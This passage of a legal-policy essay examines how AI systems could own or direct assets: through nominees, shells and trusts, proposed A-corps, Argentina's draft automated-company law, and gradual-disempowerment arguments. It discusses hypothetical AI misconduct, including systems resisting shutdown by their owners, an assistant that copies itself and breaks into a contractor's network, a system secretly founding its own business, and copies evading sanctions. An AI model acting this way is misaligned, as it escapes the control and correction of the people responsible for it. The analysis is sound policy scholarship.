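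A strict disclosure rule would force a company controlled by software to admit that no human controlled it or to lie about who did. Even such a rule would not detect the software directly, but LoPucki thinks it would help, because investigators of ordinary financial crime report that front men usually confess when the police confront them.

Finally, LoPucki argues that competition between governments blocks reform. Governments earn money by registering companies, founders can register wherever they like, and some small jurisdictions depend on the income. Filing fees and franchise taxes provided 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that asked more questions would risk losing business to one that asked fewer, so he expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

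Some later laws fit this prediction. Vermont has created a type of LLC that can use a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, for some or all of its governance. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have denied personhood to AI. Lawyers on the Paul, Weiss podcast *The Personhood Predicament* describe the successful American bans as broad but clear. But these bans don't test LoPucki's claim well, because software could not register a company in its own name anyway, so a state loses no registration fees by denying it personhood. A better test would be whether a state that depends on those fees starts asking every company who, or what, directs it.

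### Why he expects crime

LoPucki thinks algorithmic entities would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial work because they would have a comparative advantage there. An AI-run company would compete with human-run firms on roughly equal terms in legal business, but in crime its human competitors risk prison. The police cannot arrest an algorithm, and seizing one company would not affect a copy that ran another. He adds that an algorithm would have no sympathy for its victims unless someone had programmed it to, whereas there are things almost any human boss would refuse to do.

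The company matters because it gives the algorithm an identity. Without an identity, a program could still encrypt people's files and demand a ransom in bitcoin, but it could not rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. Inventing a human identity would be fraud, and people would eventually expect to meet the person. A company is lawful and familiar, and nobody finds it odd when a different employee comes to each meeting.

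Bayern was less worried, arguing that an AI system could already do a great deal "with a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person", so doing without the collaborator would let it do little more. LoPucki replied that a human in control can feel shame and fear arrest. That matters, but an AI-run company would still need people to do its offline work, and the police can arrest those people or persuade them to inform.

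His assumption about ruthlessness also fits the software of 2018 better than current AI systems, which learn from human writing and whose developers train them to refuse many criminal requests. That training can fail, so he may turn out to be right, but having no body does not by itself make an AI system ruthless.

A ban might reduce the number of algorithmic entities, but a larger share of those left might be used for crime. LoPucki mentions that a donor might create one to run a charity, because human trustees sometimes ignore a donor's wishes. A ban would probably deter such a donor, but it would not stop a money launderer. LoPucki would not accept this effect as a reason to permit the entities. He thinks people should not even experiment with them, and his only doubt is whether governments can prevent it.

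### Four routes that need a willing human

An AI system can also direct wealth without a company that has no members, by working through people who have the right to own things. The arrangements around Petra's flats are one way to do this, and a directed trust is another. A trustee normally decides how to invest the trust's assets. In a directed trust, the terms give that decision to someone else, often an investment adviser, and the trustee, who holds title, must generally follow the adviser's directions. Many American states recognise such trusts, and Bayern lists trust law among the other possible sources of legal powers for algorithms.

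| Route | Who holds title | What the AI system decides | What it depends on | Would a ban like Ohio's reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nominee | The nominee | What to buy, sell and spend | The nominee's honesty and wish for further fees | Only if someone sues and proves the link; the assets would then go to whoever is responsible for the system |
| Shell company | The company | What the company does, through a director who signs | An owner who does not interfere | Barely; the system cannot be a manager, but a human director may follow its advice |
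| Trust with a directed trustee | The trustee | Investments, through an adviser who passes on its choices | The adviser's cooperation and beneficiaries who do not object | Barely; the trustee and adviser are both persons, though the clause on "managed" assets could cause a dispute |
| Compliant operator | The operator | Day-to-day use of the assets | The operator's consent or inattention | Hardly at all; the assets already belong to the operator, who may be negligent if someone suffers harm |

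The trust protects the assets better than a nominee does. Its beneficiaries could sue a trustee who ran off with the money, whereas an AI system cheated by Nadia could not sue her. The threat of a lawsuit makes theft less likely, and the system would go on directing whatever the beneficiaries recovered. But having beneficiaries also makes it more likely that someone will ask why the adviser approves everything a program suggests.

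All four routes rely on well-established law, although the people involved may breach their duties. A director who signs without thinking may be failing the company, and an adviser who never reviews the program's choices may be failing the beneficiaries. A court is unlikely to hear about such a breach unless the company or a beneficiary complains.

These arrangements depend on a contested reading of the law only when they try to remove the humans. Bayern's company with no members depends on one, and his pair of companies probably does too, although the case against the pair is weaker. A trust whose terms named the AI system itself as adviser would also depend on one, because the system is not a person and could not hold the post. A court would have to treat the system's output as a fact that triggers the trustee's duty, just as Bayern treats a program's output in an operating agreement.

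Even if Scherer is right about LLCs, therefore, all the routes in the table remain open. A legislature that tried to close them would find it hard to distinguish an autonomous company from a nearly autonomous one, a problem Bayern (2019) raises in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. For example, a company whose only member approves every proposal from a program still has a human owner, and she may genuinely agree with all of them.

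The dispute matters more for how secure an AI system's control would be. If courts upheld a company that no human could interfere with, an AI system could build up assets through it for decades without relying on any one person's loyalty. If courts refused, it would need people like Nadia and Petra, and either of them could quickly end the arrangement.

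## The case for a registered way to hold assets

If people like Nadia are going to hold assets for AI systems anyway, a government could instead offer an open legal form for holding them and record who uses it. Officials would then know more about the assets AI systems direct. Some legal scholars also expect AI systems with assets to behave better, because they would have something to lose. Suleyman takes nearly the opposite position, that AI systems should have no rights so that people can always switch them off. Salib and Goldstein think a capable system with no rights has every reason to stop people from doing that.

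### Something to lose

Salib and Goldstein consider systems that could carry out long-term plans in the real world at least as well as people can, with goals that only partly match their owners' goals. Under the default rule, the owner may switch off or reprogram such a system at any time. The owner will usually want to, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can work this out, so it has a reason to resist early, and the owner has a reason to act before it does. Both would be better off if they left each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

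Threatening the system with punishment would not help much. It cannot pay a fine because it owns nothing, and if it already expects its owner to shut it down, threatening to shut it down for fraud changes very little. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more powerful, and the right would help the system only at humans' expense.

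Trade can leave both sides better off. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans give an AI system computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for the cure for a deadly cancer. No court would enforce that bargain today, and the developer could forbid it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The system could then count on getting the computing power, keep it, and sue anyone who took it. Once it was earning from thousands of these bargains, it would lose them all if it fought humans.

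The bargains have to be fairly small so that a court can enforce them. If humans and AI systems signed a contract not to destroy each other, nobody would be left to sue after a breach. The argument does not require AI systems to be conscious. Salib and Goldstein cite the corporation as a precedent, whose goals often differ from everyone else's.

Similar reasoning suggests that hidden assets might be worse than registered ones. An AI system that works through Nadia also has something to lose, but it may lose everything if somebody finds out, however well it has behaved. In an invented example, a system directs £1 million and could commit a fraud worth £200,000. If the assets are registered, they are safe while the system is honest, and the fraud carries a 30 per cent chance of losing them. That is an expected loss of £300,000, so the fraud is not worth committing. If the assets are hidden,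 the authorities already have a 25 per cent chance of finding and seizing them, and the fraud raises this to 30 per cent. The fraud then adds only £50,000 to the expected loss, so it is worth committing.

The example assumes that the government leaves registered assets alone as long as the system behaves. If ministers seized them after every alarming news story, registering assets would be riskier than hiding them. Property rights therefore also depend on a promise that humans might break. But many people would want it kept, because the system's suppliers, lenders and customers would lose money if the government took its assets.

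Trade also keeps the peace only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to be true for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. An AI system that was better than any human at both medical research and inspecting flats might still pay people to do the inspections, since each hour it spent on them would be an hour lost to research. This depends on computing power being scarce. If the system could cheaply run another copy of itself to inspect flats, it would have less reason to hire anyone.

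Suleyman's worry about shutdown also remains, because assets could give a system both a reason to resist and the money to do it. Salib and Goldstein say that private law rights are not a complete solution and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. Their case depends on trade being worth more to the system than a fight, and there is no direct evidence yet of how a system capable of such a conflict would weigh the two.

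### How an A-corp would work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a more cautious version in which humans stay on the record as owners. They start with the problem of identifying which AI system did what. In their opening story, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the change.

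Their solution is the A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation. If Petra turned her lettings business into one, she would be on record as its owner, because the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. The A-corp would own the flats, the bank account and the computing power in its own name, and it could sue and be sued, so it would not need Nadia.

So far an A-corp is much like an ordinary company, but others would verify its acts differently. An ordinary company acts through people whose identity and authority others can check. If Nadia signs as a director, the bank can look up whether she is one. An AI system is much harder to check, because it can copy itself, split up or disappear. Each A-corp would therefore have a secure digital certificate, and nothing would legally count as an act of the A-corp without it.

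Petra would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then do anything on the company's behalf that the law allowed. The manager could pass narrower permissions down to other AI systems. For example, a maintenance agent might be able to spend up to £500 on a repair and a lettings agent to sign tenancies of up to a year, while only the manager could buy or sell a flat.

If the maintenance agent then ordered a £5,000 boiler, the order would not bind the A-corp, because the agent's permission did not cover it. The supplier could have checked the permission before delivering, as a shop checks a bank card before handing over the goods, so the rule is less harsh on him than it seems. The design relies on suppliers, lenders and banks making a habit of checking.

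### Tying an act to a human

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI system's actions and a human responsible for them "thin" identity. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. When an A-corp signs a contract or sells a flat, the certificate identifies the A-corp, and the ownership record identifies Petra. She would not automatically have to pay for any harm, but she could be liable if she could reasonably have prevented it.

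Even people who intend no harm have a reason to avoid this kind of link, because if their AI system might injure somebody, they would rather the injury were hard to trace. Humans can already hide behind layers of subsidiaries, and, as Arbel and colleagues point out, starting another copy of an AI model is far easier than setting up another company.

The certificate works best for acts that somebody wants the law to recognise. A buyer needs a valid contract to own a flat, so the A-corp has to show its certificate. An agent that breaks into a defence contractor's network needs no contract and would be unlikely to identify itself. The certificate might still help investigators, because the agent has to run on somebody's computers. If the firms that rent out computing power dealt only with registered A-corps, investigators might be able to trace the break-in to the A-corp that paid for the computing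 power. Arbel and colleagues therefore think voluntary adoption would not be enough.

An identifiable owner may also be the wrong person. Nadia could use her own name, address and passport to register an A-corp for Petra, or for an AI system that paid her a monthly fee. The record would satisfy the rule but mislead anyone who relied on it. Requiring human owners guarantees that there is someone to question, unlike in Bayern's company with no members, but that person may not know anything.

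### Making the AI system careful

Tracing an act to Petra does little to prevent harm if she could not have foreseen it. She might have chosen the system sensibly and supervised it as closely as anyone could expect. She might also be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee going on a murderous rampage when the law can hold only Walmart liable. They argue that the law needs some way to influence the employee directly, because he knows what he is planning and can most easily stop himself, and they think the same is true of AI systems.

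A court that wants to penalise an AI system has to know which one it is dealing with, because penalising the wrong one would deter nobody. It has to establish what Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity, which means picking out a lasting agent with a coherent set of goals. That is much harder than finding a human owner. The assistant in the story and its seventeen copies could be one agent or eighteen, and they might disagree with each other.

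The A-corp would let a court penalise the company without first solving this puzzle. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems inside each A-corp to organise themselves into something that behaves like a single agent. Whatever its goals, an AI system needs money, energy and above all computing power, all of which are scarce. The A-corp owns these resources, and anyone with full use of the certificate can spend them. A manager with plans of its own would therefore give wide permissions only to systems it was sure shared its goals. It would audit them regularly and test new ones before trusting them.

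Some careless managers might give the certificate to a system that spent the money on something else, or that committed crimes for which the A-corp took the blame. Those A-corps would lose money, fall behind competitors and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be the ones that consistently pursue one set of goals, usually those of their senior AI managers. A fine would then take resources from the systems best able to prevent the harm, so those systems would take precautions even if they cared nothing about the law.

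This prediction may be too optimistic about how fast the market would settle. Competition also punishes badly run human companies, but some of them last for decades. The process would work partly through failures, each of which might involve an AI system stealing a company's money. A-corps might also lose out to businesses that hide their assets and pay no damages.

The survivors would also be good at holding on to resources. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety researchers usually see goal-seeking systems' tendency to gather resources as a danger, but reply that the same tendency gives the law a way to influence those systems. Their reply is reasonable while courts can still take the resources away, but weaker if an A-corp becomes so rich or useful that no government wants to take them.

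### What the human owners keep

An A-corp gives AI systems fewer rights than Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would let the AI system itself own the flats. In an A-corp, the company holds title to the flats, Petra owns the company, and the AI manager has day-to-day control. Because the AI system owns nothing, a legislature could create A-corps without deciding whether an AI system can ever be a legal person.

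Some bans would still hinder A-corps. The personhood laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah might not apply, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Ohio's House Bill 469 would be a bigger obstacle because it would bar AI managers. That would rule out a company that humans own and officials can see, but it wouldn't stop Nadia from signing whatever a hidden system sends her.

Human ownership complicates the argument about incentives. If Petra had a shareholder's usual powers, she could take out the profits and replace the system as manager. If she emptied the account every week, the system would have little to lose, and the threat of a fine would deter her more than it deterred the system. If the A-corp's rules stopped her from taking the money, the system would have more to lose, but she would be closer to one of Bayern's 1,000 members, who appear on the record but cannot stop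 anything. A-corps could fall anywhere between these extremes, and a legislature would have to decide how much power an owner may give up.

Arbel and colleagues' proposal is less opposed to LoPucki's than they suggest. They present it as a reversal because he wanted to prohibit algorithms from running businesses, but he feared companies in which no human could be found, and an A-corp must have a human owner on record. He would still object that owners could register in whichever country required the least information. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could require proper registration before an A-corp sold to its customers or used its computing power.

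### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's executive branch has drafted a law with some of the same features. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), dated 28 May, would replace a company law in force since 1972. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as any company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor other human resources for its ordinary operation. The term is a label, not a separate type of company. Such a company would have to declare its status in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

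A supplier could see from the label what kind of business it was dealing with, but a company could easily avoid the label. If Nadia signs the documents for Petra's company, even without reading them, the company uses a human for its ordinary operation, so it would fall outside the definition even though an AI system made every decision. Article 14 itself sets no penalty for a company that fails to declare when it should.

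Press accounts differ on whether an automated company needs shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes AI agents that own and operate a company "with no shareholders at all", and says human shareholders would be optional. A commentary on the Argentine news site Infobae says the members would still be humans or legal persons.

The draft supports Infobae on the main point. Under Article 1, a company exists when "one or more persons" commit themselves to contribute to it, share its profits and bear its losses. An AI system is not a person in Argentina and the draft does not make it one, so it cannot be a member, and a company cannot start without members. But Article 24 lets companies be members of other companies, and expressly allows one single-member company to belong to another. The shareholder on record therefore need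 not be human, so The Next Web is right in that narrow sense that human shareholders are optional, though it is wrong that a company could have no shareholders.

The draft also deals with nominees more directly than any of the American bills. Article 20 prohibits hidden members, apparent members and people who lend their names, and Article 21 makes them liable without limit for what the company cannot pay. If Nadia held shares for Petra, both would be taking a serious risk. The rule is harder to apply if an AI system is giving the orders, because Nadia could argue that software cannot be a hidden member when it cannot be a member at all. But she would still have lent her name, and a court might decide that this was enough to make her liable.

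Creditors would have a claim on the company's own assets, because Article 14 makes an automated company liable "with its assets" for damage its algorithms or AI agents cause. Members risk only what they have agreed to put in, and Article 18 extends this protection to unpaid wages and tax. Article 30 lets members set the company's capital at any amount. Infobae's commentary raises the concern that many automated companies would own little except the computers they run on, so a creditor who won in court might recover only used computers.

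The cyclist hit by the lorry would have other options in Argentina. Article 102 allows a company's administrators to use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure the system and supervise its results. She would have to show that the administrators were at fault, because Article 101 rules out strict liability. Under Article 3, a court can also hold the company's members or controllers responsible if they used the company to frustrate other people's rights. The court does not need proof that they meant to, but it must use this power sparingly.

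It is less clear whether the administrators must be human. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the version that reached the Senate as allowing AI agents to fill a company's board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. But the draft of 28 May suggests that administrators must be human. Article 92 requires any company that serves as an administrator to name one human to do the job, and Article 102 treats AI as something that administrators use. It would be odd for the law to require a human when a company serves as an administrator but not when an AI does.

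### The separate form for decentralised organisations

The draft also creates a new type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These run wholly or partly on a protocol, a set of technical rules that can make decisions and share out profits automatically. Their members typically hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares. This type of company is the closest in the draft to one that runs itself, but it also has some of the strictest identity rules.

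Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, who acts for it whenever an act needs a human. The DAO also needs a promoter, the person who sets it up. The Next Web mentions that the promoter has unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations at formation. Under Article 262, that liability covers only the obligations involved in setting up and registering the DAO, and it passes to the DAO after registration, so someone the protocol defrauded a year later could not rely on it. The representative would be liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the statutes or instructions.

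The founding document does not have to list members, and the promoter need not be one. The DAO must instead have a mechanism that lets only identified people or companies acquire its tokens, and it must keep each token linked to its holder's identity at all times. The authorities can cancel the DAO's registration if the mechanism is missing. If someone changes the protocol to remove the mechanism, Article 265 dissolves the DAO automatically once the change is registered. An AI system could run the protocol but could not lawfully hold the tokens.

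Inspectors would have less access to the protocol itself, because Article 264 prevents them from examining parts protected as intellectual property or trade secrets unless they have a court order. They could see who held the tokens more easily than what made the decisions, though knowing what made the decisions is often more useful for measuring AI control.

| Form | Who holds title | Who owns the company | Who must be on record | What pays for damage |
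|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI ownership, as Salib and Goldstein propose | The AI system | No company needed | No human owner | The AI system's assets |
| A-corp | The company | Identifiable humans | The human owners | The company's assets, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Argentine automated company, May draft | The company | One or more persons, who may be companies | Members and administrators | The company's assets, and administrators at fault |
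| Argentine DAO, May draft | The company | Identified holders of shares or tokens | Promoter and human representative | The company's assets, and a representative who broke the rules |

The two Argentine forms would make AI-run businesses more visible, but they would mostly show who was involved, not how much money the businesses had. Article 7 lets anyone read each company's file on the public register for free, but keeps accounts and other financial information out of it. A researcher could count the companies with "Automatizada" in their names but couldn't learn from the register how much they held.

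Some Argentine critics expect the reform to make ownership harder to trace. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups, calls the companies bill "the vehicle that erases the trail". Infobae's commentary objects more specifically that digital shares could conceal the real owners and the source of their money. The rules on DAO tokens answer part of this complaint, as long as somebody checks that the identity mechanism works, but they do not prevent the identified holder from being a company owned by another company.

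### Harari and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that the reform would remove the human who answers for a company's decisions. He based part of his case on President Javier Milei's own comparison of the new companies to the Dutch East India Company. As The Next Web reports, Harari pointed out that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the site of Jayakarta.

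Milei replied on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that legal personhood lets an organisation hold its own assets and puts its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run firms really are more dangerous than human ones, he wrote, then people need more help identifying the assets they can claim. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection.

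Registration is a good answer when nobody is operating the AI system. If a program earns money online after its creator has died, a person it injures would be better off with a registered company to sue than with an untraceable digital wallet. Ohio's bill would offer that person little help.

This answer is weaker when there is an operator. The cyclist can already claim against everything the haulage company owns. If the company moves the AI system into an automated subsidiary, she can claim only against the subsidiary's clearly identified net worth of £40,000. Identifying the assets is useful only if there are enough of them, and Milei's reply proposes neither minimum capital nor compulsory insurance. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* similarly argues, for Harari's side, that a victim needs somebody to claim against more than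 she needs a technical account of the algorithm.

Harari and Milei also disagreed about punishment. Harari thinks prison cannot deter an AI system, but according to Milei, he also said that bankruptcy would be like death for one and that it would do anything to avoid it. Milei thought these claims were inconsistent. He argued that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI system, an AI-run firm has more at stake than a human executive who risks only prison, so it should be more careful to stay within the law.

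Milei's conclusion assumes that the AI system stops running when the company fails. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires warn that AI systems can be copied and run in several places at once, as iProfesional reports. The company might go bankrupt while the same system carried on running three others. Even a system that depended on one company might not become cautious. When a company is nearly insolvent, a reckless gamble can save it, and the creditors bear most of the loss if the gamble fails. A system that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also hide money or lie to creditors, which is presumably why Harari was worried.

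Arbel and colleagues make a more careful version of Milei's argument. In their version, an AI system behaves because its company owns the resources the system needs for its goals, and because the A-corp's certificate controls who can spend them. The system doesn't have to fear the end of the company for its own sake. Argentina's draft lets the company hold assets but has no equivalent of the certificate, so it gives AI managers less reason to guard against other systems acting in the company's name.

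Milei had the stronger argument about Jayakarta. The Dutch East India Company could wage war, govern territory and sign treaties because the state had given it those powers, and an automated company would have none of them. He also said that AI would probably lower the cost of starting a business and so lead to many small firms instead of a few huge ones. That could happen, but a thousand small companies might all run on the same AI system, and a company register would not necessarily show it.

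### A responsible human after all

The government defended the bill in the Senate before beginning to retreat. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented the bill to the General Legislation Committee in June. The bill raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

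On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, told the committee that automated companies would need someone accountable for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that she promised "concrete, physical, human" control. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also describes the change as a response to weeks of objections.

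Bullrich suggested that the board should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, which iProfesional took to mean either a human being or a company. If a company would qualify, the amendment could have failed to do what she said it would. Article 92 of the May draft would address this by requiring any company on a board to appoint a named human and share liability for what that human does. If the Senate drops that article, the responsible party could be another shell company instead of a human.

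The retreat was also smaller than it looked, because the May draft already required a human representative for every DAO and left administrators liable for the AI systems they used. A competent controller on the board would mainly make it harder for an administrator to claim that nobody could have understood the system. Requiring one would bring the automated company closer to an A-corp, although an A-corp must have a human owner and Bullrich would require only a human supervisor. An owner can usually replace the AI system and claim the profits, while a supervisor may only be able to object and resign.

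Other Argentine legislators have proposed human responsibility from the outset. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the lower house, would recognise automated companies and DAOs and provide for identifying companies' real owners. The registers are also in dispute, because Argentina's provinces run their own. One provincial senate's resolution, the Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, lists the articles on company registration among the parts of the government's bill that affect provincial powers.

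The government's bill was still in the Senate when iProfesional reported on it after Bullrich's announcement. The full Senate was not due to debate it before the second week of September, and no vote is known to have taken place. Until the bill passes, a business in Argentina can use as much AI as it likes, but it cannot register as an automated company.

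## The case that control matters and title does not

A ban on AI ownership and a register of AI-run assets both deal with whose name is on the record. Suppose the record correctly shows that Petra owns a company and the company owns some flats, but an AI system makes every decision because she likes it that way. A ban would not change this arrangement, and a register would only confirm that the flats are hers. If most owners did the same, AI systems could direct much of an economy that belonged entirely to people.

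Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something like this could happen without any AI system trying to gain power. People and firms would bring it about through ordinary commercial decisions, without nominees, deceit or broken laws. The argument also covers culture and the state, but the economic part is the most relevant to ownership.

### How people could keep their property and lose the decisions

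The argument starts from the claim that the economy serves people because their work is worth paying for. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so firms have a reason to make those things. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour.

AI could remove that condition. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Somebody using a calculator still had to know what to calculate, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do that part too. Wages would then shrink as a share of national income. People would also have less influence through what they buy, unless there were far more redistribution than now.

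People who own companies would still have money, but they would have a reason to let AI systems decide how to use it. AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers. A firm that insisted on human review would then lose business to firms that didn't. Even close supervision might not preserve much human influence, because the work would be too fast and complicated for people to follow.

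One possible result is what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which GDP grows and people stay rich through shares or state payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. Another is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

How fast this happens depends on how much return owners give up by reviewing their AI systems' decisions. Suppose Petra and her neighbour each start with £1 million of flats and reinvest everything they earn. Petra leaves all the decisions to her system and makes 7 per cent a year, while her neighbour reviews every decision and makes 5 per cent. After 20 years Petra has about £3.9 million and her neighbour about £2.7 million, so the neighbour's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 41 per cent. That change is slow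 and the neighbour is still doing well, so a rapid loss of human control would require careful owners to copy Petra or go out of business.

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of states and top AI companies would be unlikely to lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals those leaders didn't want. Ordinary citizens could lose influence once their labour had little value, but power would probably pass to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. If so, title to property would matter a great deal, because it would help determine who was in that group.

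Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital protects people for long. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs, however, were owners too, so the example shows that people can lose power by owning the wrong assets, not that ownership stops mattering.

The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for much of their work, wages would keep some of their influence.

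*Gradual Disempowerment* includes limits on AI ownership among its remedies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to measure control directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend unsupervised. Those figures would include Petra's flats, which a count of AI-owned property would miss.

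### Telling a proxy from an owner who has stopped deciding

Petra and Nadia may both sign whatever the system sends them, but for different reasons. Nadia holds assets that are not hers and follows instructions because somebody pays her to, so she loses her fee if she refuses. Petra owns her assets and receives proposals, which she can turn down without breaking a promise to anyone.

An investigator could look for the payments to Nadia and the messages telling her what to do. In Petra's case, the investigator would find a landlord who trusts her software. Argentina's draft prohibition on lending one's name could apply to Nadia but not to Petra, because Petra hasn't lent her name to anyone.

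In practice the system may control both women's assets equally, and the best test is what happens when one of them refuses. If Petra rejects a flat and the system drops it, she still has a veto, though she rarely uses it. The veto is worth much less if she cannot judge a flat without asking the system, or if the system buys the same flat through another company. Competition could also make the veto too expensive to use without changing her legal right to it.

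Any rule about control would therefore have to cover some honest owners as well as proxies. Such a rule would intrude more than a ban on AI ownership, because the law generally lets people neglect their own investments. Some legal proposals avoid this problem by leaving owners alone and making someone or something legally responsible for what an AI system does.

### Finding an owner for what the system earns

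Fagan would assign both the income and the liability to whoever is behind the system. In his example, a company called Parent builds Orphan AI to look for inventions that could link existing patents, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI keeps some of the inventions, sets up a company of its own and sells medical software based on them. Fagan thinks current law would probably prevent such a company from lasting, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it could.

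Fagan would give the company and its profits to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of one thing also gets whatever is closely connected to it. The owner of a cow gets the calf, and the owner of a sum of money gets the interest. An AI system can work far from its maker and without the maker's help, so Fagan finds a better comparison in the rules for goods mixed together. Those rules favour whoever supplied the more valuable part. He thinks Parent did, because Orphan AI could not have done anything if Parent had not created it.

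His economic reason is that Parent would invest less in such systems if it could lose what they produced. He opposes splitting the profits for the same reason. A court could also hold Parent strictly liable for harm, even if it had programmed the system responsibly and could not have foreseen what happened.

The example is easier than many real cases because Parent both built and ran the system. Petra only subscribes to hers, so if it started a secret business, accession would not clearly settle whether the profits belonged to her or to the developer. Ohio's House Bill 469 has the same difficulty.

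Some systems will have no traceable owner, perhaps because their owners lost track of them or hid the connection to avoid tax. If a system runs on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs on rented cloud servers, he would treat it like a wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it. The first person to decrypt the system and take custody of it would become its owner and take on the resulting taxes and liabilities.

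Governments or charities could offer a bounty when a system was not worth the cost of catching. Fagan thinks declaring all such systems state property would be useless, because the government would still have to catch them and would have driven away everyone else who might try. He acknowledges that computer crime laws forbid much of this hunting today. Relaxing them would be risky, because a bounty hunter could easily break into the account of an owner who had never lost anything.

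He also considers making the AI system a legal person that pays its own taxes, but rejects the idea because it would not stop earnings from being hidden. Like a human owner, the AI system could create other, untraceable systems that appeared to work independently but secretly sent it their earnings.

Of the four proxy routes, Fagan's rules work best against a shell company an AI system has set up for itself, if somebody can trace the system's maker. They could also reach flats in Nadia's name if somebody proved she held them for the system, and a bounty might tempt her to help. They work poorly against a directed trust, whose beneficiaries already have rights to its assets. They do nothing about a compliant operator such as Petra, who already owns everything the rules would give her.

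### Duties without the usual rights

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that requiring every AI system to have a human sponsor would not be enough. Their example is a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and injures somebody years after its owner dies. The sponsor may have died or be hiding behind anonymous companies. Even a sponsor who is alive and easy to find may argue that he could not have foreseen what the system did.

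Leibo and colleagues take their model from shipping law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or shielded by shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship to compensate the victim. None of this requires the ship to be conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the rights of a human being.

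A court would also need something to seize. The paper suggests a version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings, with the owner's liability limited to what was in the fund. An AI system might similarly need registered capital or insurance. The amount would matter to the cyclist hit by the lorry, since a small fund with the same limit on liability would leave her worse off than the default rule would.

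Leibo and colleagues discuss a weakness in the comparison with ships. Unlike a ship, an AI system under sanctions might copy itself and start again with new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon one company and its debts and open another. They therefore suggest requiring AI systems that do business to hold a registration certificate, which a court could revoke. The few firms that provide the large, general models on which people build AI agents could refuse to serve any system without a certificate. Other people might even be allowed to seize an outlawed system's assets.

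That would hurt a system that rented its model from one of those firms. It would hurt much less if the system could run an openly available model on its own computers.

The proposal sometimes includes ownership. One sample bundle, for an autonomous agent with a fixed goal, includes rights to own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely, along with duties such as transparency. A legislature could remove the property right, but a court would then have less to take and rely more on insurance and the threat of revocation. Even a version with duties and no rights would conflict with Ohio's bill, which rules out AI liability.

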